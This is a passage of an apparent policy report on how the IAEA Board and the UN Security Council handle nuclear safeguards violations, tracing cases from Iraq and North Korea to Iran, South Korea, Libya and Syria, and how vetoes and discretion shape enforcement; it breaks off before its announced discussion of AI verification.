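# How great powers shape the enforcement of international verification regimes, and what this means for AI

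## Who is supposed to enforce the rules that inspectors check?

Under an international verification regime, an international body checks whether states keep their promises about weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, runs the best-known regime, and its inspectors keep track of nuclear material in most countries. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does comparable work for the ban on chemical weapons. Both bodies can find and report violations but have little power to punish them. That power lies mainly with the United Nations Security Council, where any one of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block a decision. In this report, the great powers are these five, and above all the United States, Russia and China.

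The similar bodies proposed for checking agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would face a harder version of this problem. They would have to inspect the United States and China, the two strongest AI powers, which the main nuclear treaty exempts from compulsory inspection.

### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

That treaty is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose text is published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. It divides its parties into two classes according to whether they had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Those that had are nuclear-weapon states, and they are the same five states that hold permanent seats on the Security Council.

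Every other party counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state and gives up nuclear weapons under Article II. In exchange, Article IV recognises its right to civilian nuclear technology, and parties able to help with that technology promise to do so. The five promise in Article I not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear-weapon state build them. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

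The inspection rules divide states in the same way. Article III requires only the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, the declarations, accounting and inspections that the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. The disarmament promise in Article VI has no deadline, and no inspectorate checks it. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states can also veto any amendment to the treaty.

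The NPT sets no penalty for violations. It mentions the Security Council only once, in Article X, which requires a state to notify the Council and the other parties to the treaty three months before it withdraws.

*IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020) describes three tiers of states in practice. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, wrote it for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Non-nuclear-weapon states sign comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all their nuclear material. The NPT's five nuclear-weapon states have "voluntary offer" agreements, under which each government chooses which civilian facilities to open to inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and accept safeguards only on particular items, so most of what matters to their weapons programmes is outside safeguards.

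Safeguards agreements cover nearly all states in the lowest-risk tier, while inspection is thinnest in the states that have nuclear weapons. The IAEA counted 191 states with some kind of safeguards agreement in force on 30 June 2025. Of these, 144 also had an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives the agency more information and wider access. Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan were the only non-nuclear-armed states that still lacked a comprehensive agreement at the end of 2024, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

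The chemical weapons regime has no such exempt class. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, every party, including the United States and Russia, renounces the weapons and accepts inspection. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) describes how the OPCW investigates allegations of non-compliance and how the Convention bars the sale of certain chemicals to states outside it. But the regime has no separate enforcer, and Roberts calls the Security Council the court of last resort for both the chemical and nuclear treaties.

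### "After detection, what?"

Verification means gathering and assessing evidence on whether a state keeps its commitments. Enforcement means penalizing a violator or compelling it to comply again. Negotiators have tended to concentrate on verification and hope that enforcement would follow.

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a study for the RAND Corporation, the American strategist Fred Iklé examined the idea that the risk of detection will not deter a would-be violator who expects to come out ahead anyway. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay the following January, he turned this into the question that people still cite, "After Detection—What?" The essay started from the claim that "detecting violations is not enough". A government tempted to cheat will think about how to escape the penalty if inspectors catch it, as well as how to avoid getting caught. If the expected penalty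 for cheating is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty imposed, then it is zero when no penalty is imposed, even with a detection rate of 95 per cent.

Iklé also asked which penalties might work, as Roberts recounts. He thought world opinion would do little, because people soon forget. Economic and political sanctions might restrain a cautious violator, but governments would find them hard to maintain once they conflicted with other interests. Military measures that merely restored the earlier balance would also be a weak deterrent, because a violator could gain by cheating undetected and would be no worse off than before if caught. Iklé put most faith in responses that would leave the violator worse off than if it had kept the agreement, such as a large enough military build-up. Those responses are also expensive for the enforcer and risk an arms race.

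Enforcement needs a state willing to bear the burden. Iklé was writing mainly about a nuclear test ban in a world of two hostile blocs, where the injured party had strong reason to respond. But when a treaty includes nearly every state, a violation in one region may hardly affect most of the other parties. Roberts observed this in the 1990s, when Middle Eastern members of the NPT took little interest in North Korea's violations and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's.

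The postwar answer, of sorts, is to assign enforcement to the UN Security Council, a standing body responsible for international peace. Roberts notes that Iklé hardly anticipated this role for the Council.

### Four steps from a violation to a consequence

In the nuclear case, four things have to happen before a violator pays a price. The decisions sit with different people under different texts.

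| Step | Who decides | Under which text |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | IAEA inspectors and analysts, under the Director General | The state's safeguards agreement; IAEA Statute, Article XII |
| Judgement | The IAEA's Board of Governors (35 states) | IAEA Statute, Article XII.C; the safeguards agreement |
| Report to the Security Council | The Board of Governors | IAEA Statute, Articles III.B.4 and XII.C |
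| Response | The Security Council (15 states, five with a veto) | UN Charter, Chapter VII |

The Secretariat, the IAEA's professional staff, is responsible for detecting violations. It compares a state's own accounts with what inspectors find on site, and with camera records, satellite images and information from other governments. UNIDIR describes a mismatch as more serious once it involves a "significant quantity", roughly enough material to make a bomb, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. The state first gets a chance to explain the mismatch.

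The IAEA Statute forbids staff to take instructions from any outside source, so this step is formally free of politics. But UNIDIR points out that finding a clandestine plant usually takes intelligence capabilities, and the agency has none of its own, so it relies on states that have them.

Governments judge whether a state has complied. In *Safeguards Noncompliance*, Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department before Heinonen, firmly distinguishes the Secretariat, a technical body, from the Board, a political one. The outgoing Board designates the members most advanced in nuclear technology, which in practice keeps all five great powers on it, and the IAEA's full membership elects the other 22. Each governor has one vote, and a simple majority of those voting decides most questions, including noncompliance. No member has a veto, so a great power that wants to protect a friendly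 state has to find enough votes.

The Board's judgement also covers only whether a state has breached its safeguards agreement. The IAEA is not an organ of the NPT, as UNIDIR stresses, and has no authority to rule on whether a state has complied with the treaty as a whole.

After a non-compliance finding, the Board calls on the state to remedy the violation. It can also cut off IAEA assistance, ask for the return of materials and equipment, and recommend that the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all members, suspend the state's membership rights, which requires a two-thirds vote. These penalties hurt only a state that values the agency's help. A government building a bomb in secret has presumably decided that it can do without technical assistance. UNIDIR therefore treats the report to the Security Council as the IAEA's key means of enforcement.

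In practice, the IAEA Board chooses whether, when and for what purpose to report noncompliance to the Security Council, although Article XII.C of the Statute reads as if the report were automatic. *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay, 2016) recalls that the Board reported Romania and Libya "for information purposes only", and that the Council understood no action was expected and took none.

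The fourth step, at the Security Council, is the one backed by force. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can declare a situation a threat to international peace, and then order sanctions that bind every UN member or authorise military action. Goldschmidt observes that only a Chapter VII resolution, not a Board decision, can give the IAEA binding rights of access beyond those in the Additional Protocol. The Council has five permanent members and ten members elected by the General Assembly for two-year terms. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) explains that a negative vote by any permanent member defeats a resolution.

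The Council is allowed to do all this, but not obliged to. A report from Vienna brings a case before it without creating a duty to act. Roberts thinks the arrangement assumes only that the five permanent members' interests will converge when a threat is dire enough, even if they disagree about world affairs in general. In 1992 they went some way towards saying that proliferation would count as such a threat, when they declared that they would treat the spread of weapons of mass destruction as a danger to peace and follow it up together. In 2001 Roberts judged their performance on Iraq and North Korea disappointing.

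Goldschmidt argues more bluntly that the regime's weakest link is the response to non-compliance, after the inspectors have done their part. On this account, Iran and North Korea defied the rules partly because they hoped that at least one permanent member would block effective sanctions for economic or geopolitical reasons. This is close to what Iklé had warned of, except that the violator can now rely on a friendly state's veto to escape the penalty.

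Chemical weapons cases follow a similar path to the Security Council, but through the OPCW's member-state bodies instead of the IAEA Board.

### Iran, twice

Iran has gone through this process twice, with very different results. In September 2005 the Board found it in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, and in February 2006 reported it to the Security Council. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and, when Iran refused, passed a series of sanctions resolutions (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

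The second round began on 12 June 2025, when the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. (The Arms Control Association dates this finding to June 2026. But according to The Express Tribune (2026), the Board's later referral cites the 2025 decision as the finding and the June 2026 resolution as a demand that Iran declare its remaining enriched uranium.) Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has since kept inspectors out of the damaged facilities. Nobody outside Iran can now verify the location of some 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade.

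On 9 September 2026, the IAEA Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council again (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*). Russia, China and Niger voted against.

Russia and China both hold vetoes in the UN Security Council in New York. Eight days later they vetoed an American draft that would have kept in place the panel of experts who monitor UN sanctions on Iran. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports 11 votes in favour and two abstentions. The Council did meet on the referral in October, over Russian and Chinese objections, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026), a report by Iran's state broadcaster, PressTV. The Arms Control Association considers action against Tehran unlikely. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation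 that works to prevent wars, told Gauquelin and Zappei that the referral was "an exercise in futility".

Circumstances differed between the two rounds, which limits the comparison. By 2026 a permanent member of the Council had bombed the sites that Iran was supposed to open, and Iran's ambassador to the IAEA argued that the damage made safe access materially impossible. The older UN sanctions had also come back into force in 2025, which left the Council with less to add. Still, the NPT, the IAEA Statute and the Council's powers under the Charter were the same in both years, yet Russia and China let the resolutions through after the first report and obstructed action after the second.

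A formal mandate is what a treaty, statute or resolution requires or allows a body to do. How much do the outcomes of verification depend on such mandates, and how much on the choices of a few powerful states?

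## How does the IAEA decide that a state has broken the rules?

On paper, the IAEA has almost no choice about what happens after it detects a violation. Article XII.C of its 1957 Statute uses "shall" at every step. Inspectors shall report any non-compliance to the Director General, who shall pass the report to the Board. The Board shall call on the state to remedy the violation, and shall report the matter to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

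In practice, the IAEA has applied its Statute much more loosely. Between 1991 and 2015 the Secretariat reported eight states to the Board for violations. The Board found six of them in non-compliance and made no finding against the other two. It reported two of the six to the Council "for information" only, and it waited more than four months after finding Iran in non-compliance before reporting the case. *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015) reviewed all eight cases and concluded that none had followed the procedure in the Statute.

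### Two texts that do not match

The drafters of Article XII.C had IAEA assistance projects in mind, which they expected to be the agency's main business. Governments came to apply the article to all safeguards. After the NPT, they negotiated a model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. It never uses the word "non-compliance", but two of its paragraphs cover the subject.

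Under paragraph 18, the Board can tell a state to take an action without delay if it decides that the action is "essential and urgent" for checking that nuclear material has not gone into weapons. It can do this even during a formal dispute over the agreement, and it does not have to accuse the state of a violation first or inform the Council.

Paragraph 19 covers suspected diversion of nuclear material to weapons. It applies when the Board finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board "may" then make the reports described in Article XII.C, after giving the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

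Because of the double negative, the Board does not have to show that a state diverted anything. It can act if inspectors are unable to rule diversion out, for instance because the state keeps them away from a building. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, traces this to the negotiators of the model agreement, who wanted to let the Board act without a definitive finding. Inspectors are unlikely ever to find a bomb, so requiring proof would have made the system useless. Carlson still thinks the Board needs enough evidence to conclude that diversion is more likely than not, which is the usual standard in international fact-finding.

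Paragraph 19 therefore lowers the evidence that the Board needs, and also replaces the duty to report with a choice.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Statute or the safeguards agreement prevails. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA legal adviser, argues that the agreement does, because the Statute's safeguards provisions take effect only through such agreements, and because some states that have signed one do not belong to the IAEA. Others argue that the Statute binds the Board regardless of the terms of any particular agreement, and that paragraph 19 itself refers back to Article XII.C. Carlson once proposed a compromise, quoted by Findlay, in which Article XII.C would govern clear violations, such as a refusal to admit inspectors, and paragraph 19 would also cover investigations that end inconclusively. The Board has never issued guidance on the point.

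### What counts as non-compliance?

The Board has not adopted a definition of non-compliance either. The Secretariat's glossary defines it as a violation of a safeguards agreement, which is circular, and the glossary has no legal force. Carlson takes the term to mean a material breach, one that defeats the purpose of the treaty, arguing that nothing less would deserve the Security Council's attention. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009) defines it more broadly, to include any state that deliberately hides nuclear material or activities or fails to declare them over a long period. Under this definition, a plausible military purpose makes the violation more serious but is not required.

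Without a definition, the Secretariat uses its judgement to filter cases. Inspectors first try to resolve a problem on the spot. If they fail, it goes to the head of the safeguards department, who also sends the Director General a monthly list of discrepancies. Most of these have ordinary causes such as broken equipment.

Some of these decisions are close. In the case of North Korea, which later tested a nuclear device in 2006, the first gap between what the country had declared and what inspectors found was 60 grams, below the IAEA's technical threshold of 100 grams for a discrepancy. Olli Heinonen, then an inspector, wanted to report it to the Director General anyway, because the North Koreans had been evasive and there was probably more material. Safeguards staff argued at length before reporting it.

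The Director General can also choose whether to settle a problem privately with the government concerned, brief the Board orally or send it a written report. The prospect of a report can be enough to make a government back down. After inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Egypt in 2007 and 2008, the Egyptian ambassador sent the agency an angry letter accusing it of incompetence or ill intent. Mohamed ElBaradei, the Director General and an Egyptian himself, threatened to take the whole file to the Board, and the agency received a conciliatory letter within days.

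Once a case reaches the Board, the governors seldom use the penalties they can impose themselves, such as cutting off assistance, and prefer to report the case to the Council. In June 1994 the Board suspended technical assistance to North Korea, except for medical projects, and three days later North Korea left the agency. Findlay explains that governors fear this reaction because a state that leaves the IAEA may also leave the NPT and its inspections.

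### Eight cases

The table follows Findlay's account of the cases up to 2015, which predates the Board's 2025 and 2026 votes on Iran. Votes are listed as for, against, abstaining.

| State | Conduct | Finding of non-compliance | How the Board decided | Report to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Secret weapons programme | July 1991 | Resolution, 31–1–3 | Yes, though the Council was already handling the case |
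| Romania | Undeclared separation of about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985 | June 1992 | Chair's statement, no vote | For information |
| North Korea | Inaccurate plutonium declaration; refusal of a special inspection | April 1993 | Resolution, 28–2–4 | Yes, April 1993 |
| Iran | Undeclared enrichment and plutonium work, concealed for years | September 2005 | Resolution, 22–1–12 | Yes, February 2006 (27–3–5) |
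| Libya | Undeclared enrichment programme; possession of weapon designs | March 2004 | Resolution | For information |
| South Korea | Undeclared enrichment and plutonium experiments | None | Chair's conclusion, no vote | No |
| Egypt | Undeclared uranium, thorium and irradiation experiments | None | Chair's summary, no vote | No |
| Syria | Undeclared building that was "very likely" a reactor | June 2011 | Resolution, 17–6–11 | Yes, June 2011 |

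Support for findings fell from 31 votes on Iraq to 17 on Syria. All five great powers sponsored the Iraq resolution, but China voted against the one on North Korea, and Russia and China voted against the one on Syria. These votes did not stop the findings because no state has a veto at the IAEA. Findlay attributes the decline largely to a widening split between Western governments and the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries. He also suggests that later cases were technically less clear and that accused states had begun to support each other.

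The Syrian case shows that the Board needs little proof to find that a state broke the rules when enough governments want that finding. Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in September 2007. Seven months later, the United States told the IAEA that the building had been a reactor. Inspectors visited the site once, in June 2008, after Syria had razed the ruins and put up a new building. Their samples contained particles of processed uranium, which Syria said came from Israeli bombs. Syria then refused further access.

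In May 2011 Yukiya Amano, ElBaradei's successor, told the Board that the agency's "best assessment" was that the building had very likely been a reactor. Two weeks later the Board found that Syria had broken the rules by failing to declare the building and hand over its design. Russia objected that a site that no longer existed could not threaten international peace. Bruno Pellaud, a former head of the safeguards department, thought the agency should first have asked for a special inspection, because a refusal would have made the case much stronger. Western governments had pressed ElBaradei to ask for one, but according to a leaked American cable, a British foreign policy adviser warned Amano that he could not "slay too many dragons at once", meaning Syria and Iran.

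### Reports "for information"

The Board invented a kind of report for Romania that requires no action from the Security Council, although neither the Statute nor the safeguards agreements provide for one. In April 1992 the country's new government asked for a special inspection after discovering that the Ceaușescu regime had secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium. Hans Blix, then Director General, told the Board that small quantities did not excuse a state from its obligations. The Board was satisfied that Romania had corrected the violation, and asked Blix to inform the Council "for information purposes". ElBaradei later wrote that the new government had wanted to discredit the old one further.

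Libya's case was far more serious. In December 2003 it announced that it would give up a nuclear weapons programme. It had worked secretly on enrichment for more than a decade and owned documents on how to build a bomb. The Board found it in non-compliance, praised it for cooperating, and again reported the case for information only. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Libya wanted to be sure that no government would treat the report as grounds for an attack. Governors also hoped that lenient treatment would encourage Iran to disclose its nuclear activities fully.

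The Board cannot tell the Council what to do with a report. But the Council's five permanent members also sit on the Board, so Findlay infers that they all at least went along with the arrangement. The label signals that the great powers have already agreed not to act on the case.

In April 2004 the Security Council's president issued a statement welcoming Libya's decision. According to Goldschmidt, the United States then ended sanctions and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism, France negotiated nuclear cooperation, and Libya took an elected seat on the Council in January 2008. A formal finding need not lead to punishment, which makes it harder to explain why the Board would avoid making one against a friendly state.

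### Iran and South Korea

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. When ElBaradei visited the following February, Iranian officials admitted that Natanz was an enrichment plant. Inspectors also confirmed that Iran had imported uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, without declaring it.

ElBaradei sent the Board his first written report in June 2003. The United States pressed him to use the word "non-compliance" in it and lobbied other governors for an immediate finding. The word mattered because Article XII.C of the Statute seemed to send the case straight to the Council if the Director General used it and the Board agreed. John Bolton, then the senior American official for arms control, later wrote that he wanted the case there so that Washington could seek sanctions.

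France, Germany and the United Kingdom wanted to wait before reporting Iran to the UN Security Council. On 21 October 2003 their foreign ministers went to Tehran and obtained a promise that Iran would suspend enrichment and sign an Additional Protocol. In return, they told Iran that if it kept its promise, the Board should be able to resolve the immediate situation. Goldschmidt writes that this was generally understood as a commitment not to seek a report to the Security Council that November.

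ElBaradei asked the IAEA's lawyers whether he had to use the word "non-compliance". After studying the Statute, the various kinds of safeguards agreement and earlier cases, they advised him that he did not. He could decide whether and when to report non-compliance and what to call it, and they considered "breach" and "failure to comply" to mean the same thing. They also concluded that the Board could act without a finding of non-compliance, and that it did not have to inform the Security Council even after making one. That last conclusion is hard to reconcile with the word "shall" in Article XII.C. Goldschmidt rejects it, and holds that the Board must report a finding but may choose when. The agency did not share the lawyers' conclusion with the Board.

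On 10 November 2003 ElBaradei reported "breaches" of Iran's obligation to comply. He added that there was no evidence so far linking the hidden work to a weapons programme. The American governor responded by accusing the agency of dismissing facts that its own investigation had uncovered. In its resolution later that month, the Board adopted ElBaradei's wording and made no finding of non-compliance.

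ElBaradei said the wording was meant to avoid prejudging the Board's decision. But he also feared that Iran, under too much pressure, would follow North Korea out of the NPT, and the failure of inspections to prevent the invasion of Iraq had affected him deeply. Critics, including Australia's delegation, complained that he had let politics influence a technical judgement. Findlay thinks one could equally argue that the Secretariat stayed out of politics by describing the facts and leaving the verdict to governments.

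Nine months later, South Korea disclosed that scientists at a state research institute had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000. It said it had discovered this while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol. Earlier experiments came to light after inspectors visited. Researchers had tested a chemical method of enrichment between 1979 and 1981, and in the early 1980s they had irradiated 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium and studied how to separate plutonium from it. South Korea had declared none of this work, and the government insisted that the scientists had acted without its knowledge.

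South Korea had been less open than its August 2004 disclosure suggested. Goldschmidt, who headed the safeguards department at the time, points out that the country had refused to acknowledge the plutonium work in 1999 and had turned down IAEA requests to visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003. The disclosure also left out some of its past uranium conversion.

American officials disagreed about whether to report South Korea to the UN Security Council. The State Department's Korea desk did not want a key ally treated like Iran, especially while Washington was trying to build pressure on North Korea. Bolton suggested reporting South Korea, which some suspected was a way to make it easier to report Iran. Seoul lobbied hard in Washington. When the Board met in November 2004, the American ambassador argued that the violation was not worth the Council's time. The Board called South Korea's failure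 to report a matter "of serious concern", noted that the quantities were not significant, and adopted no resolution. ElBaradei said afterwards that Washington had now accepted for South Korea the discretion it had opposed for Iran.

Within days the Board again put off a finding on Iran, because Tehran had just signed a new suspension deal with the Europeans, the Paris Agreement. The deal collapsed in the summer of 2005, after Iranians elected Mahmoud Ahmadinejad president and the new government restarted uranium conversion. The Europeans then proposed reporting Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China objected, so the Europeans dropped that step from the draft resolution but kept the finding. The Board passed the resolution on 24 September, and neither Russia nor China voted against it.

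The Board delayed again in November 2005 to allow time for a Russian offer to enrich uranium for Iran on Russian soil. Iran turned the offer down and in January began removing IAEA seals from its centrifuge equipment. In early February 2006 the Board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council, with five more votes in favour than the finding of non-compliance had received.

The Board made its finding in September 2005, 22 months after ElBaradei first told it of Iran's breaches. His report that September still dated the breaches to before October 2003 and contained no dramatic new evidence. But the European negotiations had failed in the meantime, so the timing of the finding depended more on diplomacy than on what inspectors had discovered.

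### Was it the conduct or the alliance?

Differences in conduct largely explain why Iran was reported to the Security Council and South Korea was not. South Korea had made milligrams of enriched uranium in a laboratory. Iran was building an enrichment plant and, by Goldschmidt's count, had used about 400 kilograms each of uranium tetrafluoride and uranium dioxide in undeclared experiments. Iran had concealed much of its programme, and other governments had exposed it. South Korea's obstruction was less consistent, and Goldschmidt accepts that there was no sign of military involvement or of a policy of concealment.

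But the earlier cases make it harder to explain why South Korea avoided both a finding of non-compliance and a report to the Council. Romania's violation involved only about 100 milligrams of plutonium, and the Board still found it non-compliant and informed the Council. Libya cooperated at least as fully as South Korea, but the Board still found it non-compliant in March of the same year and sent the Council a report, though a harmless kind because Libya had cooperated.

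South Korea's alliance with Washington is the obvious candidate to explain the remaining difference in treatment, and the American debate supports this. Goldschmidt adds that a report would have been embarrassing while South Korea was taking part in the six-country talks on North Korea's nuclear programme. But a single comparison cannot isolate the effect of the alliance, because South Korea's activities were also small-scale and it cooperated. The word "non-compliance" had also become more damaging since 1992, when Romania's new leaders were happy to see the old regime condemned. By the time of South Korea's case, no government wanted to share a category with Iran.

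Egypt's case suggests that the Board then followed precedent. In February 2005 ElBaradei reported that Egypt had repeatedly failed to declare nuclear material and facilities, including 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride and fuel rods enriched to 10 per cent. Some of the activities were decades old, but Egypt had carried out irradiation experiments between 1990 and 2003. Egypt blamed confusion about its obligations, and ElBaradei blamed sloppiness. The Board again made no finding. Goldschmidt thinks that the South Korean decision probably influenced the Board, along with Egypt's cooperation and a reluctance to group Egypt with Iran.

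### Should reporting be automatic?

Goldschmidt wants to reduce this discretion. He proposes that whenever the Director General sends the Board a special report on one country's safeguards, the Board should treat it as a report of non-compliance unless the text explicitly states otherwise. The Board could still decline to make a formal finding. He also wants the Board to retroactively adopt resolutions finding South Korea and Egypt in non-compliance, and to report both to the Security Council for information only.

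Iran has exploited the inconsistencies. Its officials maintained that the 2006 report to the Security Council had no legal basis because the inspectors had never used the word "non-compliance". Goldschmidt replies that the inspectors had not used it for Libya either. If the Board had treated all four cases of 2003 to 2005 alike, Iran would have had less to complain about.

Goldschmidt thinks the Secretariat is unlikely to respond by hiding awkward cases in its confidential annual report on safeguards, because a cover-up that later came to light would ruin the agency's credibility. He also wants the report to name uncooperative states.

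Findlay doubts that any rule could do what Goldschmidt wants. The Secretariat could use the "unless stated otherwise" clause whenever it liked, and reopening the South Korean and Egyptian cases would look like trying them twice. Guidelines would not help much either, because an accused state would dispute terms such as "significant" and "intention". The size of a violation is also a poor guide to its gravity. North Korea's small discrepancy pointed to a bomb programme, whereas South Korea's experiments did not. Under any guidelines, governors would still consider whether the accused state is an ally and whether the Council would act.

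Peter Jenkins, a former British governor on the IAEA Board, warns that if the Board adopted a precise definition of non-compliance, a majority could use it to block a report on a dangerous case that the definition didn't cover. He would rather let the Board build up something like case law.

Findlay is right that a reporting rule would not remove politics from the Board's decisions. Under Goldschmidt's proposal, the governors could still have let South Korea off in 2004. But somebody would have had to state openly that undeclared enrichment did not count as non-compliance, and defend that position the next time Iran brought it up. Findlay defends flexibility but underrates one drawback, which is that the states with the most influence on the Board are best placed to use it for their friends. In 2022 Carlson was still warning that the lack of a clear and consistent standard could damage the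 credibility of safeguards, and urged the IAEA to work out a common understanding with its members.

Findlay also thinks that the Board should report even minor or inadvertent violations to the Security Council, at least for information. On either view, the Board should have reported South Korea's case to the Council.

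## What does the Security Council do with a violation?

The Security Council does not have to act on a report from the IAEA Board, although under Article 39 of the UN Charter it "shall determine" whether a threat to peace exists. The Council alone judges whether the facts amount to a threat, and no court can order it to reach a decision. It responded to the 1993 report on North Korea with an expression of concern, but in 2006, under the same voting rules, it imposed binding sanctions after a North Korean nuclear test.

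### How one member can stop the other fourteen

The Council takes different kinds of decision under different rules, which gives a permanent member several ways to block.

| Decision | What it needs | How one permanent member can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a meeting or invite a speaker | Nine of 15 votes | It can't, unless six other members also withhold their votes |
| Impose, tighten or lift sanctions | Nine votes, with no permanent member against | Vote no |
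| Add a person or ship to a sanctions list | Consensus in a committee of all 15 members | Object, or place a "hold" on the request |
| Keep a panel of experts at work | A new resolution, usually every year | Vote no, or demand changes in return for a yes |

Article 27 of the UN Charter, reproduced on the United Nations' *Chapter V* page, sets the Council's voting rules. Procedural decisions need nine votes. On all other matters, the nine must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". Despite that wording, an abstention does not count as a veto in practice. *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, the website of a standard handbook, recounts that Resolution 2504 passed in 2020 with four of the five permanent members abstaining. A great power can therefore show its dislike of a resolution and still let it through.

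Procedural votes are rare but have become more common. *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) counts 32 by August 2025, eight of them in 2024. The veto does not apply to these votes, so Russia and China could object to the October 2026 meeting on Iran but could not prevent it.

Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only when the Council is trying to settle the dispute peacefully. The rule does not apply to sanctions, which fall under Chapter VII, so a permanent member accused of breaking sanctions can vote on them.

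The committees do most of the routine work, such as listing ships and approving exemptions for aid. A member can put a request on hold without a public vote or a speech. Since 2022 the UN General Assembly has held a debate after every veto, but a hold does not trigger one. In December 2025 the United States asked the North Korea committee to list seven ships for violating sanctions. China and Russia apparently put the request on hold until mid-June 2026, according to the *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. Any of the 15 members can place a hold, but elected members leave the Council after two years.

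The effect of a veto depends on what happens if the Council does nothing. The sanctions on Iraq and North Korea had no end date, so the United States could keep them in force on its own by vetoing any resolution to lift them. Lawyers call this a "reverse veto". A panel of experts has an end date, so Russia could close one on its own by vetoing its renewal.

### Iraq: what the inspectors found

The Council has never given inspectors more power than it gave them in Iraq. In 1991 Iraq had just lost a war over its invasion of Kuwait, and no permanent member was willing to protect it. That April the Council passed Resolution 687 by 12 votes to 1, with 2 abstentions. The resolution set the terms of the ceasefire, which required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and anything that could help it build a nuclear weapon. *UN Security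 Council's Waning Role in Addressing Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Mutalov, 2025) describes this as the first time the Council took on the enforcement role that disarmament treaties assign to it.

The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with missiles and chemical and biological weapons. The IAEA set up an Action Team for the nuclear part. Both could go anywhere in Iraq, including places it had not declared. They also had economic leverage, because paragraph 22 of the resolution kept the ban on Iraqi oil exports in place until the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed.

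Before the Gulf War, the IAEA had regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material and reported nothing wrong. In June 1991 the new inspectors photographed trucks driving off with calutrons, large magnetic machines for enriching uranium, while Iraqi guards fired into the air. In September a team found documents on bomb design, and Iraqi forces held the team in a Baghdad car park for four days, trying to recover the documents. The discovery of a large weapons programme next to inspected sites later led governments to draw up the Additional Protocol.

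UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, about 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents. Iraq denied until July 1995 that it had ever produced biological weapons agents. It admitted loading them into bombs and missile warheads only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan that August.

By October 1997 the IAEA saw no sign that Iraq could still produce a useful amount of nuclear material for weapons. UNSCOM could not reach a similar conclusion, because Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 and either could not or would not document what had happened to them.

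### How the Council lost agreement on Iraq

By then the permanent members had begun to disagree about the purpose of the sanctions. France, Russia and China wanted the Council to recognise Iraq's progress, starting with the nuclear file. They also had commercial motives. Iraq owed Russia billions of dollars for Soviet weapons, and French and Russian oil companies wanted contracts that they could not carry out under sanctions. But in March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US Secretary of State, said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq met its weapons obligations. Because the United States could veto the lifting of sanctions, its position removed most of the reward that paragraph 22 had promised Iraq for disarming.

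In October 1997 the Council threatened a travel ban on Iraqi officials who obstructed inspections. France, Russia and China abstained, and less than a week later Iraq ordered the American inspectors to leave. Confrontations continued over the following year, until Iraq stopped cooperating altogether at the end of October 1998. It let the inspectors resume work in mid-November under threat of air strikes.

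On 15 December 1998 the Council received two reports on Iraq. Richard Butler, the head of UNSCOM, wrote that Iraq had not cooperated fully and that UNSCOM could not do its job. The IAEA wrote that Iraq had cooperated well enough for the agency to do its work. The next day, while Council members were discussing the reports, American and British aircraft began four days of bombing that no new resolution had authorised. The inspectors had left Iraq hours earlier, and UNSCOM never went back.

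A year later the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA. UNMOVIC hired its own staff. UNSCOM had borrowed most of its inspectors from governments, some of which had used UNSCOM to gather intelligence. France, Russia and China abstained again, and Iraq kept the new inspectors out for almost three years.

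### Resolution 1441 and the invasion

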